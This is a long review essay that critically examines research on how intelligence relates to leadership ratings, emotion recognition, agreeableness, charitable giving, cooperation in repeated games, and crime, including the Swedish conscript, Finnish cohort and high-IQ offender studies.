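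Managers' ratings for good leadership, such as inspiring people and helping them do their work, rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The decline was statistically significant by an IQ of about 128. The analysis controlled for the managers' personality, age, gender, company and country. Ratings for bad leadership, such as being absent when needed, had no clear relation to intelligence.

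Antonakis and colleagues had predicted a peak from a theory that Simonton published in 1985. It assumes that a leader can influence people who are up to one standard deviation (15 IQ points) less intelligent than he is, and that anyone further below can't follow what he is saying. People who are more intelligent than the leader count against him, because they can find the flaws in his ideas. His influence is the share of the group who are up to 15 points below him minus the share who are above him.

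The table applies this to a group with an average IQ of 106, which is the researchers' estimate for the managers' subordinates.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent, but able to follow | More intelligent than the leader | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 34% | 50% | -16 |
| 115 | 38% | 27% | 11 |
| 124 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 133 | 18% | 4% | 14 |
| 142 | 7% | 1% | 6 |

If IQs in the group follow a bell curve, the difference is largest when the leader is 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the group's average. That is 18 IQ points, so the ideal leader of this group would have an IQ of 124. The observed peak of 120 was close enough to 124 that chance could explain the gap.

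On this theory, the problem is the gap in intelligence between leader and group, so a manager who confuses a sales team might do very well in a research laboratory. But Antonakis and colleagues estimated the subordinates' intelligence from the scores of office clerks instead of testing it, so they couldn't check whether a more intelligent team would rate the same manager higher.

Alternatively, subordinates may understand a very intelligent manager but find him distant or unlike themselves. Promotion could also contribute by creating a negative correlation between intelligence and social skills among managers, as college admissions can between intelligence and diligence among students. A company may promote a brilliant engineer despite his poor social skills, but promote a less brilliant one only if people enjoy working for her.

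The falling part of the curve is also based on very few people. Judging by the spread of scores, only about ten of the 171 managers would have had an IQ of 128 or more. Antonakis and colleagues still found the curve after several checks for unusual cases, but they said larger and more varied samples were needed.

Even if the curve is real, it describes what people thought of their managers, not how well the managers did their jobs. Antonakis and colleagues quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". They also cite earlier work in which American presidents' estimated intelligence correlated at .55 with historians' ratings of their performance, although the brightest presidents had won their elections by the narrowest margins.

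### The "clever sillies" hypothesis

In an editorial in the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, Charlton (2009) offers a more sweeping explanation of why some brilliant people are socially foolish. He builds on the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa's idea that general intelligence mainly helps with problems our ancestors never faced, such as algebra. Charlton argues that evolution gave nearly everyone good social instincts, because our ancestors dealt with other people all the time. In his view, very intelligent people override these instincts with abstract reasoning and get social questions wrong that an ordinary person would get right. He calls such people "clever sillies" and includes himself among them.

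The editorial contains no new data. Charlton cites studies in which more intelligent people were more open to new ideas, less religious and more left-wing. These studies show that intelligent people hold different opinions, but not that those opinions are foolish. He mostly assumes they are, especially the views he calls political correctness.

Research on emotion recognition counts against part of the hypothesis. If intelligence didn't help with social problems, it shouldn't correlate with skill at reading emotions. Charlton allows for a weak correlation, because brain damage can lower both intelligence and social skill, but he expects it mainly among people with low IQs. Yet Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer found a correlation of .26 in a sample of mostly university students, and the Mensa members read emotions better than the comparison group.

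Charlton could reply that these tests show what intelligent people can do when asked to read a face, while his claim is about what they usually do. One of Gillioz and colleagues' experiments gives this a little support. They flashed an emotional face and a neutral face on a screen for a tenth of a second, then showed a letter where one of the faces had been. In the comparison group, people who were especially good at understanding emotions identified the letter faster when it replaced the emotional face, which suggests that the face had drawn their attention. Mensa members showed no such difference, however well they understood emotions. The researchers think the members may have suppressed the emotional information because it didn't help with the task. But ignoring a face to find a letter is sensible and very different from having foolish ideas about society, so Charlton's hypothesis remains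 mostly untested.

### The nurse and the con artist

People who are good at recognising emotions tend to have better relationships and do better at work, according to meta-analyses that Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer cite. But people can also use this skill to exploit others, as swindlers do.

People can use tact and an understanding of others to help them or to exploit them. A nurse notices that a patient who says he is fine keeps gripping the bed rail, so she sits down and explains the operation again, more slowly. A con artist notices that a widow keeps him on the phone long after they have finished talking about her savings, so he calls every evening, asks after her grandchildren and waits three weeks before mentioning the investment. Both have understood the other person correctly and know what to say. The con artist may even be more tactful, since one careless remark could lose him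 the money.

The nurse and the con artist differ in what they want, which no test of emotion recognition measures. A course in reading faces would probably make both better at their work. Psychopathy is an extreme case, but ordinary salesmen, negotiators and jealous partners can also use what they know about people against them.

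## Kindness, giving and cooperation

It is harder to study whether intelligent people are more likely to care about others than whether they are more likely to understand them, partly because people help each other for very different reasons.

Suppose a woman drives her neighbour to the airport at five in the morning. The act is kind because he benefits, and psychologists count it as prosocial behaviour whatever her motive. If she did it because she wants his holiday to go well, it came from a kind disposition, and her concern for him is a final goal. If she did it so that he will feed her cats in August, and would stop helping if he stopped feeding them, she is cooperating for her own benefit, and helping him is only a means to that.

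Intelligence is almost unrelated to how kind people say they are. It is modestly related to some acts of kindness, and in the right conditions it has a large effect on cooperation that benefits the person cooperating.

### Agreeableness and one very large survey

Agreeableness is the personality trait of getting on with others, and psychologists usually measure it by asking people to describe themselves. Its two aspects are compassion (concern for others) and politeness (restraint and respect for rules of conduct). A surgeon who is rude to everyone but sits up all night with a frightened patient is compassionate without being polite.

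*Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, an appendix to Stanek and Ones's *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), pooled 375 results from 329,621 people and found a correlation of -.01 between agreeableness and general mental ability. Someone with an IQ of 130 would therefore be expected to score at the 49th percentile of agreeableness. The correlation varies by setting, and Stanek and Ones estimate that it lies between -.12 and .09 in 80% of settings. Several narrower traits within agreeableness also had correlations with general mental ability close to zero: .00 for cooperativeness, .02 for nurturance and -.05 for tender-mindedness, each based on about 7,000 to 11,000 people.

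*Of Anchors & Sails* reports that more intelligent people tend to be more compassionate but less polite, two opposite relations that could average out to near zero. The compassion result is fragile, even though it draws on data from hundreds of thousands of people.

Across 17 samples with 357,568 people, compassion correlated .26 with general mental ability, which is between medium and large on the benchmarks that Stanek and Ones use. But one sample, a 1960 survey of American high-school students called Project Talent, supplied about 99% of the people and therefore of the weight in the average. Without it, the correlation among the remaining 3,021 people is -.01. Compassion's correlations with other mental abilities also shrink or change sign.

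| Ability | Correlation with compassion, Project Talent included | Project Talent excluded |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | .26 (357,568 people) | -.01 (3,021 people) |
| Inductive reasoning (finding the rule behind examples) | .13 (385,883) | -.05 (25,481) |
| Memory span | .21 (369,506) | .08 (8,171) |
| Originality and creativity | .19 (360,973) | .05 (238) |

A large sample protects only against chance errors. Project Talent's sample was huge and representative, but the students all answered the same questions at about the same time, so any flaw in the questions affected all of them. If good readers found it easier to see which answers sounded considerate, for instance, the survey would show a link between intelligence and compassion however many students took part.

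The other 16 samples aren't decisive either, since they average fewer than 200 people each. Still, chance alone is unlikely to have turned a true correlation of .26 into -.01, because the margin of error around -.01 runs only from -.08 to .06. The correlation for inductive reasoning is slightly negative, and it is more reliable because it comes from 39 samples and over 25,000 people. The .26 correlation may well be right for American teenagers who filled in that particular questionnaire in 1960, but researchers who used other questionnaires have not found the same link.

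The negative results for politeness have a similar weakness, although Project Talent is not the cause. Politeness correlated -.16 with knowledge of mathematics and -.22 with knowledge of general science, but both figures come from just two samples, totaling 71,946 people. Judging by the totals, the same two samples also include all but 122 of the people behind the correlation with quantitative reasoning (-.16) and all but about 2,000 of those behind the correlation with inductive reasoning (-.12). For general mental ability, Stanek and Ones found a correlation of .00 across 15 samples totaling 7,747 people.

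*Of Anchors & Sails* explains the contrast between politeness and compassion by saying that politeness takes self-restraint, which uses up mental resources, while compassion earns goodwill that a person can draw on later. Both ideas may be true, but the contrast mostly disappears when the few very large samples are excluded.

A few facets of agreeableness do have small correlations with particular abilities. People with higher verbal ability described themselves as slightly less aggressive (.12), and those with larger vocabularies as slightly less manipulative (.11). People who could quickly think of many ideas described themselves as slightly more manipulative (.15), though only 1,157 people were studied. *Of Anchors & Sails* reports 3,543 average correlations like these, so some of the small ones are probably due to chance. Modesty correlated -.13 with general mental ability, but intelligent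 people who say they are better than most people at most things may be accurate rather than vain.

### What Swedish conscripts did later in life

People's descriptions of their own kindness are easy to doubt. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) avoids this problem by using official records of what people did.

Sweden used to require young men to enlist for military service, and over 90% of each year's men went through enlistment, which included an intelligence test at 18 or 19. They had a reason to try because higher scores led to more attractive positions. Elinder and Erixson linked the scores of about 1.2 million men born between 1951 and 1979 to tax, voting and vehicle records from decades later. They counted a man as a donor if he gave an approved charity at least 200 kronor (about $20) between 2012 and 2015. They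 also checked whether he voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and whether anyone in his household owned a car that could run on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports that men who scored one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher in intelligence were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own a low-emission car.

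These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. In their manuscript, where the figures differ slightly, Elinder and Erixson also give the differences in percentage points. For charity the difference was 7.1 points, from roughly 17% of men with average ability to 24% of men one standard deviation above. Converting this difference to a correlation makes it comparable with other findings. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who say yes. With *p* at .17 this is about .38, and dividing .071 by .38 gives a correlation of about .19.

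| Act | Men of average ability | Men one standard deviation above average | Approximate correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17% | 24% | .19 |
| Voted in the European election | 43% | 56% | .26 |
| Household owned a low-emission car | 12% | 14% | .05 |

The link with giving is about as strong as the link between intelligence and recognising emotions, and the link with cars is very weak. Even so, men with the highest of the nine possible test scores were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest, and more than three times as likely to vote. Of the test's four parts, the logical and verbal ones predicted all three acts better than the spatial and technical ones did. About 3,200 women who had volunteered to enlist showed a similar pattern for giving and voting, but no clear one for cars.

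### Comparing twin brothers

Intelligent men may give more because of their upbringing rather than their intelligence. Parents who read to their children and send them to good schools may also talk to them about charity and take them along to vote. To reduce the influence of upbringing on their results, Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers, who usually share their parents, school and neighbourhood. They also adjusted for a psychological assessment at enlistment, which covered traits such as emotional stability and persistence.

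In the manuscript, which covers 5,890 pairs of twins, one standard deviation more ability was associated with being 26% more likely to give to charity, 11% more likely to vote and 13% more likely to have a low-emission car. Comparing twins with each other removed more than a third of the link between ability and giving, and nearly two-thirds of the link with voting. *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the published version has 5,786 pairs, and that the results for giving and voting held up but the difference in car ownership between brothers is no longer statistically significant.

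Comparing twin brothers makes it more plausible that intelligence itself increases giving and voting, but doesn't prove it. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and when they were born, so their method didn't distinguish identical twins from fraternal twins, who differ in many of their genes. Something that happened to only one brother, such as a serious head injury in childhood, could also have lowered his test score and made him less likely to vote.

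The link between intelligence and giving remained when researchers compared men with the same income, so intelligent men did not give more only because they earned more. In the manuscript, allowing for income, education, marriage and children barely changed the estimates for twins. Petrova reports that in the published version, education explained part of the link but income did not.

More schooling doesn't necessarily make people more generous, however. *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving* (Elinder, 2019) describes a study of a Swedish reform that lengthened primary school and put more emphasis on raising good citizens. The study found that former pupils of the new schools didn't give more to charity, donate more blood or vote more often than former pupils of the old ones. The reform provides little evidence about university, which may have a different effect.

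### Did they do it for other people?

Elinder and Erixson claim only that giving, voting and choosing a low-emission car contain a prosocial element, not that people do these things mainly to help others. Someone may vote to get a better deal for his own industry, or buy an electric car because he likes how it accelerates.

Giving money to charity is the most convincing of the acts. Tax was probably not the main reason people gave, although Swedish donors could get back 25% of what they gave if it came to at least 2,000 kronor in a year. Donations did not cluster at that threshold. Clever taxpayers may have been better at using the scheme, but the charities reported the gifts themselves once they had the donor's identity number.

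Other selfish reasons are harder to rule out. Elinder and Erixson mention the theory that giving costs intelligent people less, since they can earn the money back more easily. A gift may also show others that the giver has resources to spare, and intelligent people may see more clearly that helping others can bring favours in return. Each of these would lead intelligent people to give more without caring more about the recipients.

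Swedish registers also leave out a lot of kindness, such as spending every Saturday fixing a sister's roof or dropping small sums into collection tins. Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people may be just as helpful in other ways, or more so.

For more direct evidence of motives, they matched test scores to a survey in which 581 of the men rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. On average, a man who scored one standard deviation higher in ability rated himself .15 standard deviations higher in altruism. This seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation between intelligence and agreeableness, but the sample is small, and the two questionnaires measure different things, since someone can support many good causes and still be quarrelsome.

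More intelligent people may do more good deeds partly because they are better organised. Elinder's project included a study of vaccination against Covid-19, which protects other people as well as oneself. More intelligent Swedes were more likely to get vaccinated, and they did so sooner. But the difference almost disappeared when people received a pre-booked appointment, so less intelligent people were evidently willing to have the injection once it was easy. Voting and giving also take some organising. A voter has to work out what the European Parliament does and which party to support, and a donor has to pick a charity and set up a payment. People who don't get round to voting or giving may therefore care just as much as those who do.

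### Games with strangers

Laboratory games remove some of these complications. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money, such as $10, and that player decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the members. If there are four players and the experimenter doubles the pot, each dollar a player puts in produces $2 for the group but returns only 50 cents to that player.

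Studies of intelligence and giving in such games have had mixed results. Elinder and Erixson cite nine studies, of which four found that more intelligent people gave less, two found no link and three found that they gave more. One of those three, by Guo and colleagues, relied on questionnaires, so the evidence from games that more intelligent people give more is slightly weaker than this count implies.

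People who give less in a game don't always care less about others. Petrova mentions a theory that some generosity is a mistake, because people miscalculate what it will cost them. A player who hasn't noticed that he gets back only 50 cents of each dollar he puts in may give more than he otherwise would. If intelligent players make fewer such mistakes, they could give less than other players while caring about the group just as much. Players can also give too little because they don't see how much the group gains. The games therefore measure understanding as well as kindness, and the two are hard to separate in a single decision.

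In *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019) gave 518 Chinese undergraduates a test of grid puzzles and questionnaires about how much they helped others, how much empathy they felt and how important being a moral person was to them. Students who did better on the puzzles reported more helping. Empathy and moral identity could statistically account for the link, as we would expect if intelligence made people more empathetic and empathy made them more helpful.

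However, the students rated their own kindness. Students who like to think well of themselves will report both a lot of sympathy and a lot of helping, so the two will be correlated even if neither report is accurate. More intelligent students may also have been quicker to see which answers made a good impression. Even if every answer was honest, it is unclear which came first, because people who often help others may come to think of themselves as moral.

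### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

A dictator who gives money away gets nothing back. But in many real situations, two people who treat each other well both end up better off, although each could gain a little by cheating. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) used the following points, which were worth money to the players.

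| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 for you, 48 for your partner | 12 for you, 50 for your partner |
| You defect | 50 for you, 12 for your partner | 25 for you, 25 for your partner |

If you play only once, you earn more by defecting, whether your partner cooperates (50 instead of 48) or defects (25 instead of 12). But if your partner reasons the same way, you both get 25 instead of 48.

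Repeating the game changes this, because a partner can punish you later. Suppose that after every round there is a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so you play four rounds on average. Your partner cooperates until you defect, and from then on always defects. If you keep cooperating, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you defect from the start, you gain 2 extra points in the first round but can expect only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 points in total, which is 67 fewer.

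Proto and colleagues recruited students from various courses at the University of Warwick, none of whom had studied game theory. The students took a test of grid puzzles and came back two days later to play repeated games for 45 minutes. The researchers had put the higher scorers in some sessions and the lower scorers in others, without telling them. Each student played a repeated game with an anonymous partner until it ended at random, then began another with someone else.

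Groups of higher scorers and groups of lower scorers cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the lower scorers only about 40%. The lower scorers were students at a selective university, so they were hardly unintelligent by ordinary standards.

The difference came largely from what players did after a round in which both had cooperated. Continuing to cooperate was more profitable in the long run, but lower scorers were more likely to defect for the 2 extra points. Proto and colleagues compare this with what psychologists call goal neglect. In one experiment, people watched pairs of letters and numbers and had to read out any letter on the right until a minus sign appeared, which meant they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence more often ignored the sign, although they could state the rule when asked.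 A student in the prisoner's dilemma may likewise know that cooperation earns more in the long run and still defect to get the 50 points.

Proto and colleagues estimate that by the end of the sessions about 44% of the lower scorers were always defecting, although they could have earned 28% more by cooperating with partners who cooperated. After a partner defected, higher scorers were if anything more likely than lower scorers to defect in return.

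Lower scorers did better in sessions that mixed the two kinds of student than in sessions on their own. In the sessions with only lower scorers, the cooperation rate was about 14% lower, so players earned about 3.5 fewer points a round. Higher scorers earned more at first in the mixed sessions, but the gap closed as lower scorers learned to cooperate. The more intelligent players do not seem to have exploited the others, and they may even have taught them by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection.

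### When the advantage disappears

The more intelligent students mostly lost their advantage when Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round from 75% to 50%. Games then lasted only two rounds on average, and cooperation was low among both higher and lower scorers. In one of the four sessions of higher scorers, though, cooperation rose over time.

Cooperation can still earn you more points in the shorter game, but it is riskier. The table shows your expected total points when you and your partner each either cooperate until the other defects or always defect.

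| Chance of another round | Your strategy | Partner cooperates until you defect | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Cooperate until your partner defects | 192 | 87 |
| 75% | Always defect | 125 | 100 |
| 50% | Cooperate until your partner defects | 96 | 37 |
| 50% | Always defect | 75 | 50 |

In both versions, you lose 13 points by cooperating at first with a partner who always defects. But the gain from finding a cooperative partner falls from 67 points in the longer game to 21 in the shorter one. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile in the longer game if at least 16% of partners will do the same (13 / (13 + 67)), but in the shorter game you need at least 38% (13 / (13 + 21)). A sensible player who has met several defectors in a row may stop cooperating in the shorter game but continue in the longer one.

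Intelligence also made little difference when there was no temptation to cheat. In the Stag Hunt game, two players who both hunt a stag get 48 points each. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Once both are hunting stags, neither can gain by switching, even for a single round. Players of higher and lower intelligence both learned to hunt stags early on and kept doing so.

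Proto and colleagues found the same gap in a different game, where students were again tempted to take a small gain immediately and lose more later. Intelligence therefore seems to have helped the students mainly to hold out for the larger reward.

### Far-sighted players and kind ones

The more intelligent students started no more cooperatively than anyone else, and they mostly stopped cooperating when the game was likely to be short and cooperation was less likely to benefit them. If they had cooperated because they cared more about their partners, we would expect them to cooperate more from the first round and to carry on even when the game was likely to be short. When the researchers asked some of the students afterwards whether they cooperated because it felt right or because it made them feel nice, the more and less intelligent students gave similar answers.

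Proto and colleagues also sorted other students by agreeableness. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often in the first round with a new partner, but the difference was small by the end of the session. Agreeable students were more willing to trust a stranger, and the less agreeable ones caught up as they learned that cooperating earned them more. In another set of students, sorted by conscientiousness, the more conscientious ones cooperated less. The researchers attribute this to caution, since a careful person may not want to risk getting only 12 points by cooperating.

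In a post on LSE's business blog, the three researchers conclude that people cooperate because they are smart enough to see that it serves their own interest, and that warm feelings have only a small, passing effect. This goes too far as a claim about society, because their students played through a computer with anonymous strangers, so warm feelings had very little chance to affect their choices. Family members and old friends often help each other at a real loss to themselves.

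The experiment also doesn't show that the intelligent students were selfish. A generous player and a far-sighted selfish one would both keep cooperating in the longer game, because cooperation benefits both players over time. We can tell them apart with the dictator game, where giving costs the player money and brings nothing back. In that game, intelligence does not reliably make people more generous.

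A follow-up experiment also suggests that the cooperation was a means to an end. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew the partners were less able. In another game, two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, and each preferred a different one. When the difference between the outcomes was small, the more intelligent players tried to force through the one they preferred, and the pairs agreed less often. People don't normally care less about someone because he did badly on a puzzle test, but they may well expect him to act differently.

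## Harmful conduct: crime, cheating and large-scale wrongdoing

A person who gives nothing to charity, or who defects in a game with a stranger, does little harm. People who say that a clever person ought to have known better are usually talking about something worse, such as theft, fraud or violence.

Harmful conduct is any act that injures, robs or deceives other people, whether or not it breaks a law or anyone finds out. Criminal records match this definition only roughly. They include some acts that hurt hardly anyone. The Norwegian police data in Galloway and Pudney's *Initiation into crime* (2011), for example, cover offences from breaking the boating speed limit to treason. Criminal records also miss some harmful acts, such as a landlord not telling his tenant about a gas heater he knows is faulty, unless something goes wrong and an inspector investigates.

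Most offences never reach a court. In *The Dark Figure of Delinquency* (Minkler, Bonner and colleagues, 2022), 253 young American offenders in residential placements reported more than 25 offences for every contact with the police. Some records have the opposite problem and include too many people. *Criminal Offending among Males and Females between Ages 15 and 30* (Elonheimo, Gyllenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that Finnish police registered 60% of men born in 1981 for an offence between those ages, even leaving out minor traffic offences. A police record of that kind doesn't show that a man is unusual or wicked.

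The strength of the link between intelligence and crime depends on how researchers measure crime. According to the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime*, offenders score on average 8 to 10 IQ points lower than other people, a correlation of about -.20. When researchers use people's own reports instead of official records, the correlation is -.16 for serious offences and -.08 for minor ones. A correlation of -.08 means that the more intelligent of two people is the less delinquent one only about 53% of the time.

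### How crime varies with intelligence

Finland, like Sweden, has tested the intelligence of its conscripts. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) compared the test scores of 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987 with nine official measures of offending. Men in the lowest three of nine ability categories were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the highest three, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015). The pattern was much the same for verbal, mathematical and spatial ability.

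Offending fell in a mostly straight line as intelligence scores rose, except at the two ends. Stewart-Williams explains in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that men with the very lowest scores often offended a little less than those just above them, and that at the top the decline levelled off or slightly reversed. The study stops at age 21, when few people have had the chance to commit crimes such as embezzlement.

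Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, found a more pronounced curve in an American survey, with people of low and high IQ both offending less than those in between. Both studies found less offending among people with the lowest IQs, perhaps because they live under closer supervision, but the results differ for people with the highest IQs. Mears and Cochran also warn that statistical methods may not be able to separate IQ from social background. If hardly any children with very high scores grow up poor, researchers have few people to compare the well-off high scorers with.

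*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) is the largest study of intelligence and violent crime, covering 700,514 Swedish men and their convictions up to 2009. Among those with a full brother in the study, 6.6% had a conviction for violence. The convicted men had scored .72 standard deviations lower on cognitive ability than the rest, or about 11 IQ points. This large gap converts to a correlation of only about -.18 because few of the men were convicted. When a behaviour is rare, most people at every level of a trait never engage in it, so even a trait that strongly affects the risk can't correlate highly with the behaviour.

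Intelligence seems to protect some people more than others against offending. Ttofi, Farrington and colleagues combined 15 studies that had followed people over time and measured their intelligence before they offended. Among people already at high risk of offending, those with higher intelligence had 2.32 times the odds of not offending. If 40 out of 100 high-risk boys of lower intelligence offended, for example, about 22 out of 100 high-risk boys of higher intelligence would.

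Among people at low risk, the odds ratio was 1.33, with a margin of error from 0.88 to 2.01. That range includes 1, which would mean no protection, so intelligence may make no difference for them. Other things help keep them out of trouble, such as attentive parents, a decent school and enough money.

A large Swedish study, described in AlphaGalileo's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods*, also found a lower risk of conviction among more intelligent men. It found the same for men with high blood pressure, which is not a sign of good character. A trait can therefore predict that a man will avoid conviction without making him care about other people.

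Hutten and colleagues pooled 101 studies and found that offenders scored .44 standard deviations lower than non-offenders on cognitive tests on average, with the largest gaps in language and in understanding other people. But the gaps mostly disappeared when offenders were compared with psychiatric or other clinical patients who had not offended. Poor test performance may therefore be a sign of the disorders that many offenders have, rather than of anything specific to crime.

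### Fewer reasons to offend

Galloway and Pudney offer an explanation that doesn't depend on kindness or self-control. In their model, a teenager decides whether to commit a crime for money. If caught, he faces a penalty and a criminal record that reduces his later earnings. Even if he isn't caught, crime takes time away from school. Able people usually earn more from what they learn, so they have more to lose by committing crime.

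Two young men could each steal a motorbike worth $2,000, with a one in ten chance of being caught. A conviction would cost the first man a career worth $50,000 more to him than any job he could get with a record, so his expected loss is $5,000, which is more than the motorbike is worth. The second man has poor prospects even without a conviction and would lose only $10,000, so his expected loss is $1,000 and he can expect to gain from the theft. The two men could be equally selfish and equally good at arithmetic. The first behaves well because it suits him, like the landlord who fixes the boiler to keep his flats easy to let.

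Galloway and Pudney looked at when Norwegian men born between 1977 and 1981 first faced a criminal charge. At the ages when the risk of a first charge peaked, it was 6 to 17 times as high in the lowest ability group as in the highest, depending on the crime. After they allowed for parents' education and employment, divorce, bereavement and place of residence, the largest gap was still more than ninefold for serious theft, nearly eightfold for violence and nearly fivefold for alcohol offences.

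The large gap for theft fits the model. The gap for violence is harder to explain with it, because punching someone in a bar earns no money, although a man convicted of it can still lose his job. Galloway and Pudney accept that their model doesn't fully describe crimes without a financial motive. They also didn't test it directly against other explanations, so the data show only that it could be right.

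### Self-control

*People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 131 studies by the psychologist Ángel Romero-Martínez and his colleagues. Across 33,118 people, correlations between intelligence and aggressive behaviour ranged from -.09 to -.20. Lower intelligence was linked mainly to reactive violence, which is provoked by frustration or a threat, rather than to violence planned to get something. The researchers suggest that people who struggle to solve problems or put things into words have fewer ways to resolve an argument peacefully.

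This fits the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which lower scorers gave up a profitable partnership for 2 extra points. But intelligence doesn't necessarily remove the impulse. *Inhibition deficits of serious delinquent boys of low intelligence*, a Dutch study, found that serious delinquents were all impulsive, though those with higher IQs seemed to have better control over their thinking. Self-control can also help someone carry out a crime, such as a man who spends six months planning to poison his aunt for her house.

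### Family background and schooling

A bad childhood might both lower test scores and lead to crime, in which case neither intelligence nor self-control would matter much. Frisell and colleagues checked this by comparing brothers. Their statistical model places each man's risk of conviction on a bell curve and estimates how far it moves for each step up the nine-point ability scale, where a step equals 7.5 IQ points. Across all the men, the risk fell by .19 standard deviations per step, or .18 after adjusting for family income, having a single mother and the size of the town.

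Comparing brothers changed the figure more, to .16 for half-brothers who grew up apart, .13 for half-brothers who grew up together and .10 for full brothers. The table shows the risk for men of different ability, calculated from the study's figures for full brothers. The last column keeps the same risk at average ability but applies the weaker link found between brothers.

| IQ | Predicted share convicted of violence | Predicted share using the link between full brothers |
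|---|---|---|
| 70 | 21% | 12% |
| 85 | 11% | 8% |
| 100 | 6% | 6% |
| 115 | 2% | 4% |
| 130 | 1% | 2% |

Errors in the tests have a larger effect when brothers are compared, because brothers usually have similar ability and more of the difference between their scores is due to chance. Frisell and colleagues calculated that this alone would have reduced the figure for full brothers from .19 to between .14 and .17. It fell to .10, so something that brothers share, possibly how their parents treated them, must account for part of the link. Much of the link remains, but the method can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of impulsiveness, which is about as heritable and can also differ between brothers.

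Family income itself may affect violent crime less than it seems to. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* examined over 650,000 people in Finland and found that each extra $15,000 of family income at age 15 was associated with a 23% lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. The association disappeared when the researchers compared siblings whose family had different incomes when each was 15.

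Failure at school is a more plausible link between low intelligence and crime. A child who keeps failing may come to dislike school, play truant and meet other truants. However, Frisell and colleagues point out that intelligence scores from before children start school already predict adult crime, so failing at school can't fully explain the link. Delinquency may also lower test scores, because boys who skip lessons learn less or don't bother with the test. Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber found no support for this in a study of 13-year-old boys, *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency* (1993). The link between IQ and delinquency remained after they allowed for race, social class and how hard the boys seemed to be trying.

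### Escaping detection

Galloway and Pudney quote an old joke that prisons are full of stupid criminals because even a detective can catch them. If intelligent offenders are caught less often, official records will make them look more law-abiding than they are.

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether intelligence works mainly by helping delinquent children escape the police. If it did, delinquents without a police record should have scored higher on IQ tests than those with one. Among 13-year-olds in New Zealand, the two groups did not differ significantly, and both scored lower than children who were not delinquent.

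But most offences by thirteen-year-olds are things like shoplifting and breaking windows, where cunning makes little difference. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) used an American study that followed adolescents into adulthood, and found that offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. Frisell and colleagues also think it likely that less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse under questioning.

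Detection is unlikely to explain the whole difference in recorded crime. If Finnish men of high and low ability had committed equally many felonies, the less able would have had to be 3.6 times as likely to be convicted. That might be true of tax fraud, but it is hard to believe of assaults in front of witnesses. Galloway and Pudney's model also implies that if intelligent teenagers are harder to catch, they should commit more crime than they otherwise would, because it is less risky for them. Skill at avoiding arrest would then both reduce the real gap in offending and make the recorded gap overstate it.

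Having more to lose, better self-control, an easier childhood and skill at avoiding arrest probably all contribute to the lower rate of recorded crime among intelligent people, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes. All four could lower the rate even if intelligent people cared no more about their victims than other people do.

### Offenders with very high IQs

Few studies of crime include many people with IQs above 130. In *High-IQ Crime*, the criminologist James Oleson describes a survey of 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 and a comparison group of 756 with an average of 115.4. The questionnaire covered 72 offences, from drug use and traffic crimes to professional misconduct and violence. To his surprise, a larger share of the high-IQ group reported offending, and the group also reported offending more often.

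The same was true of violence. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) analysed eight offences on the questionnaire. They included robbery, serious assault, kidnapping and homicide, but also carrying a concealed weapon, constructing an explosive device and attempting suicide, which need not harm anyone else.

The way Oleson found his participants is a bigger problem. According to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society even more selective than Mensa, while others came from elite universities and a few from prisons. Members of such a society, like those of Mensa, are an unusual sample, and those willing to return a long postal questionnaire about their crimes may be even more unusual. Including prisoners also guaranteed that the group contained some offenders.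 Oleson surveyed the high-IQ group in 1997 and the comparison group in 2004. The comparison group was also about one standard deviation above average in intelligence, so the study can't show how either group compares with the general population.

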